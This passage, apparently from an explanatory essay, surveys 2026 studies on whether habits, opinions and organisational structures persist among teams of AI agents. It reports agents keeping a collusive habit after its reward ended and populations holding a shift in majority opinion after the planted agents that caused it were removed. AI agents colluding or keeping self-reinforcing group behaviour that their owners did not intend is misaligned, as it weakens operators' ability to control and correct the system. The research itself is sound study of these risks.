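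The nearest evidence is about shared habits and opinions. In the closest test, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs of agents mostly kept a shared habit after the reward that had produced it ended, but dropped the habit when they lost their memory.

A group can also keep a habit that none of its members remembers acquiring. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. On one question, the population's majority view changed and did not change back, although the agents had no record of past conversations. Each agent was responding to the others' current opinions, so the new majority sustained itself. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation: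 a population that had reached agreement under pressure stayed in full agreement after the pressure fell to zero.

A founding structure might last in the same way, with each agent following it because the others do. This conformity would protect the structure if agents were replaced one at a time, since each newcomer would join a majority that already followed it, but not if the owner replaced them all at once. A division of labor is also harder to sustain than an opinion. An agent loses nothing by sharing the majority's view, but sending each claim through four departments takes extra work every time, and a capable agent may notice.

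One reason for the lack of a direct test is the way tools for running teams of agents are built. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), which simulates a year at a software company, notes that the usual tools were not mainly designed to keep track of an organization over time. In many such systems, the program that enforces the structure is also the only place that stores it. An experimenter who switched that program off would remove both the rule and the only record of it. If the agents then dropped the structure, nobody could tell whether they had rejected it or never known it.
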